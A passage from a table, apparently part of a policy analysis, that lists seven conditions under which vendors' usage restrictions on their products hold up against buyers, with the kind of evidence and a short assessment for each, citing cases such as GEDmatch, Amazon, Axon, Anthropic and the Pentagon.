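|---|---|---|---|
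| 1 | The vendor hosts the product | Practice | Several vendors cut off hosted users, while devices and leaked copies kept working |
| 2 | Breaches are visible | Practice | Responses repeatedly followed publicity, but hidden breaches are missing from the record |
| 3 | Outsiders can enforce the rule | Text | The legal mechanism is clear, but the orders are few and recent |
| 4 | Buyers have few substitutes | Availability | Amazon and Axon make a good pair, but the Pentagon found replacements within months |
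| 5 | The buyer can't compel or punish | Text and practice | A warrant overrode GEDmatch's rule, but Anthropic kept its limits under heavy pressure |
| 6 | The rule is narrow | Text | Trimming a broad rule always leaves a narrow one, so the comparison is biased |
| 7 | The whole industry shares the rule | Availability | The one clear success also had central banks behind it |
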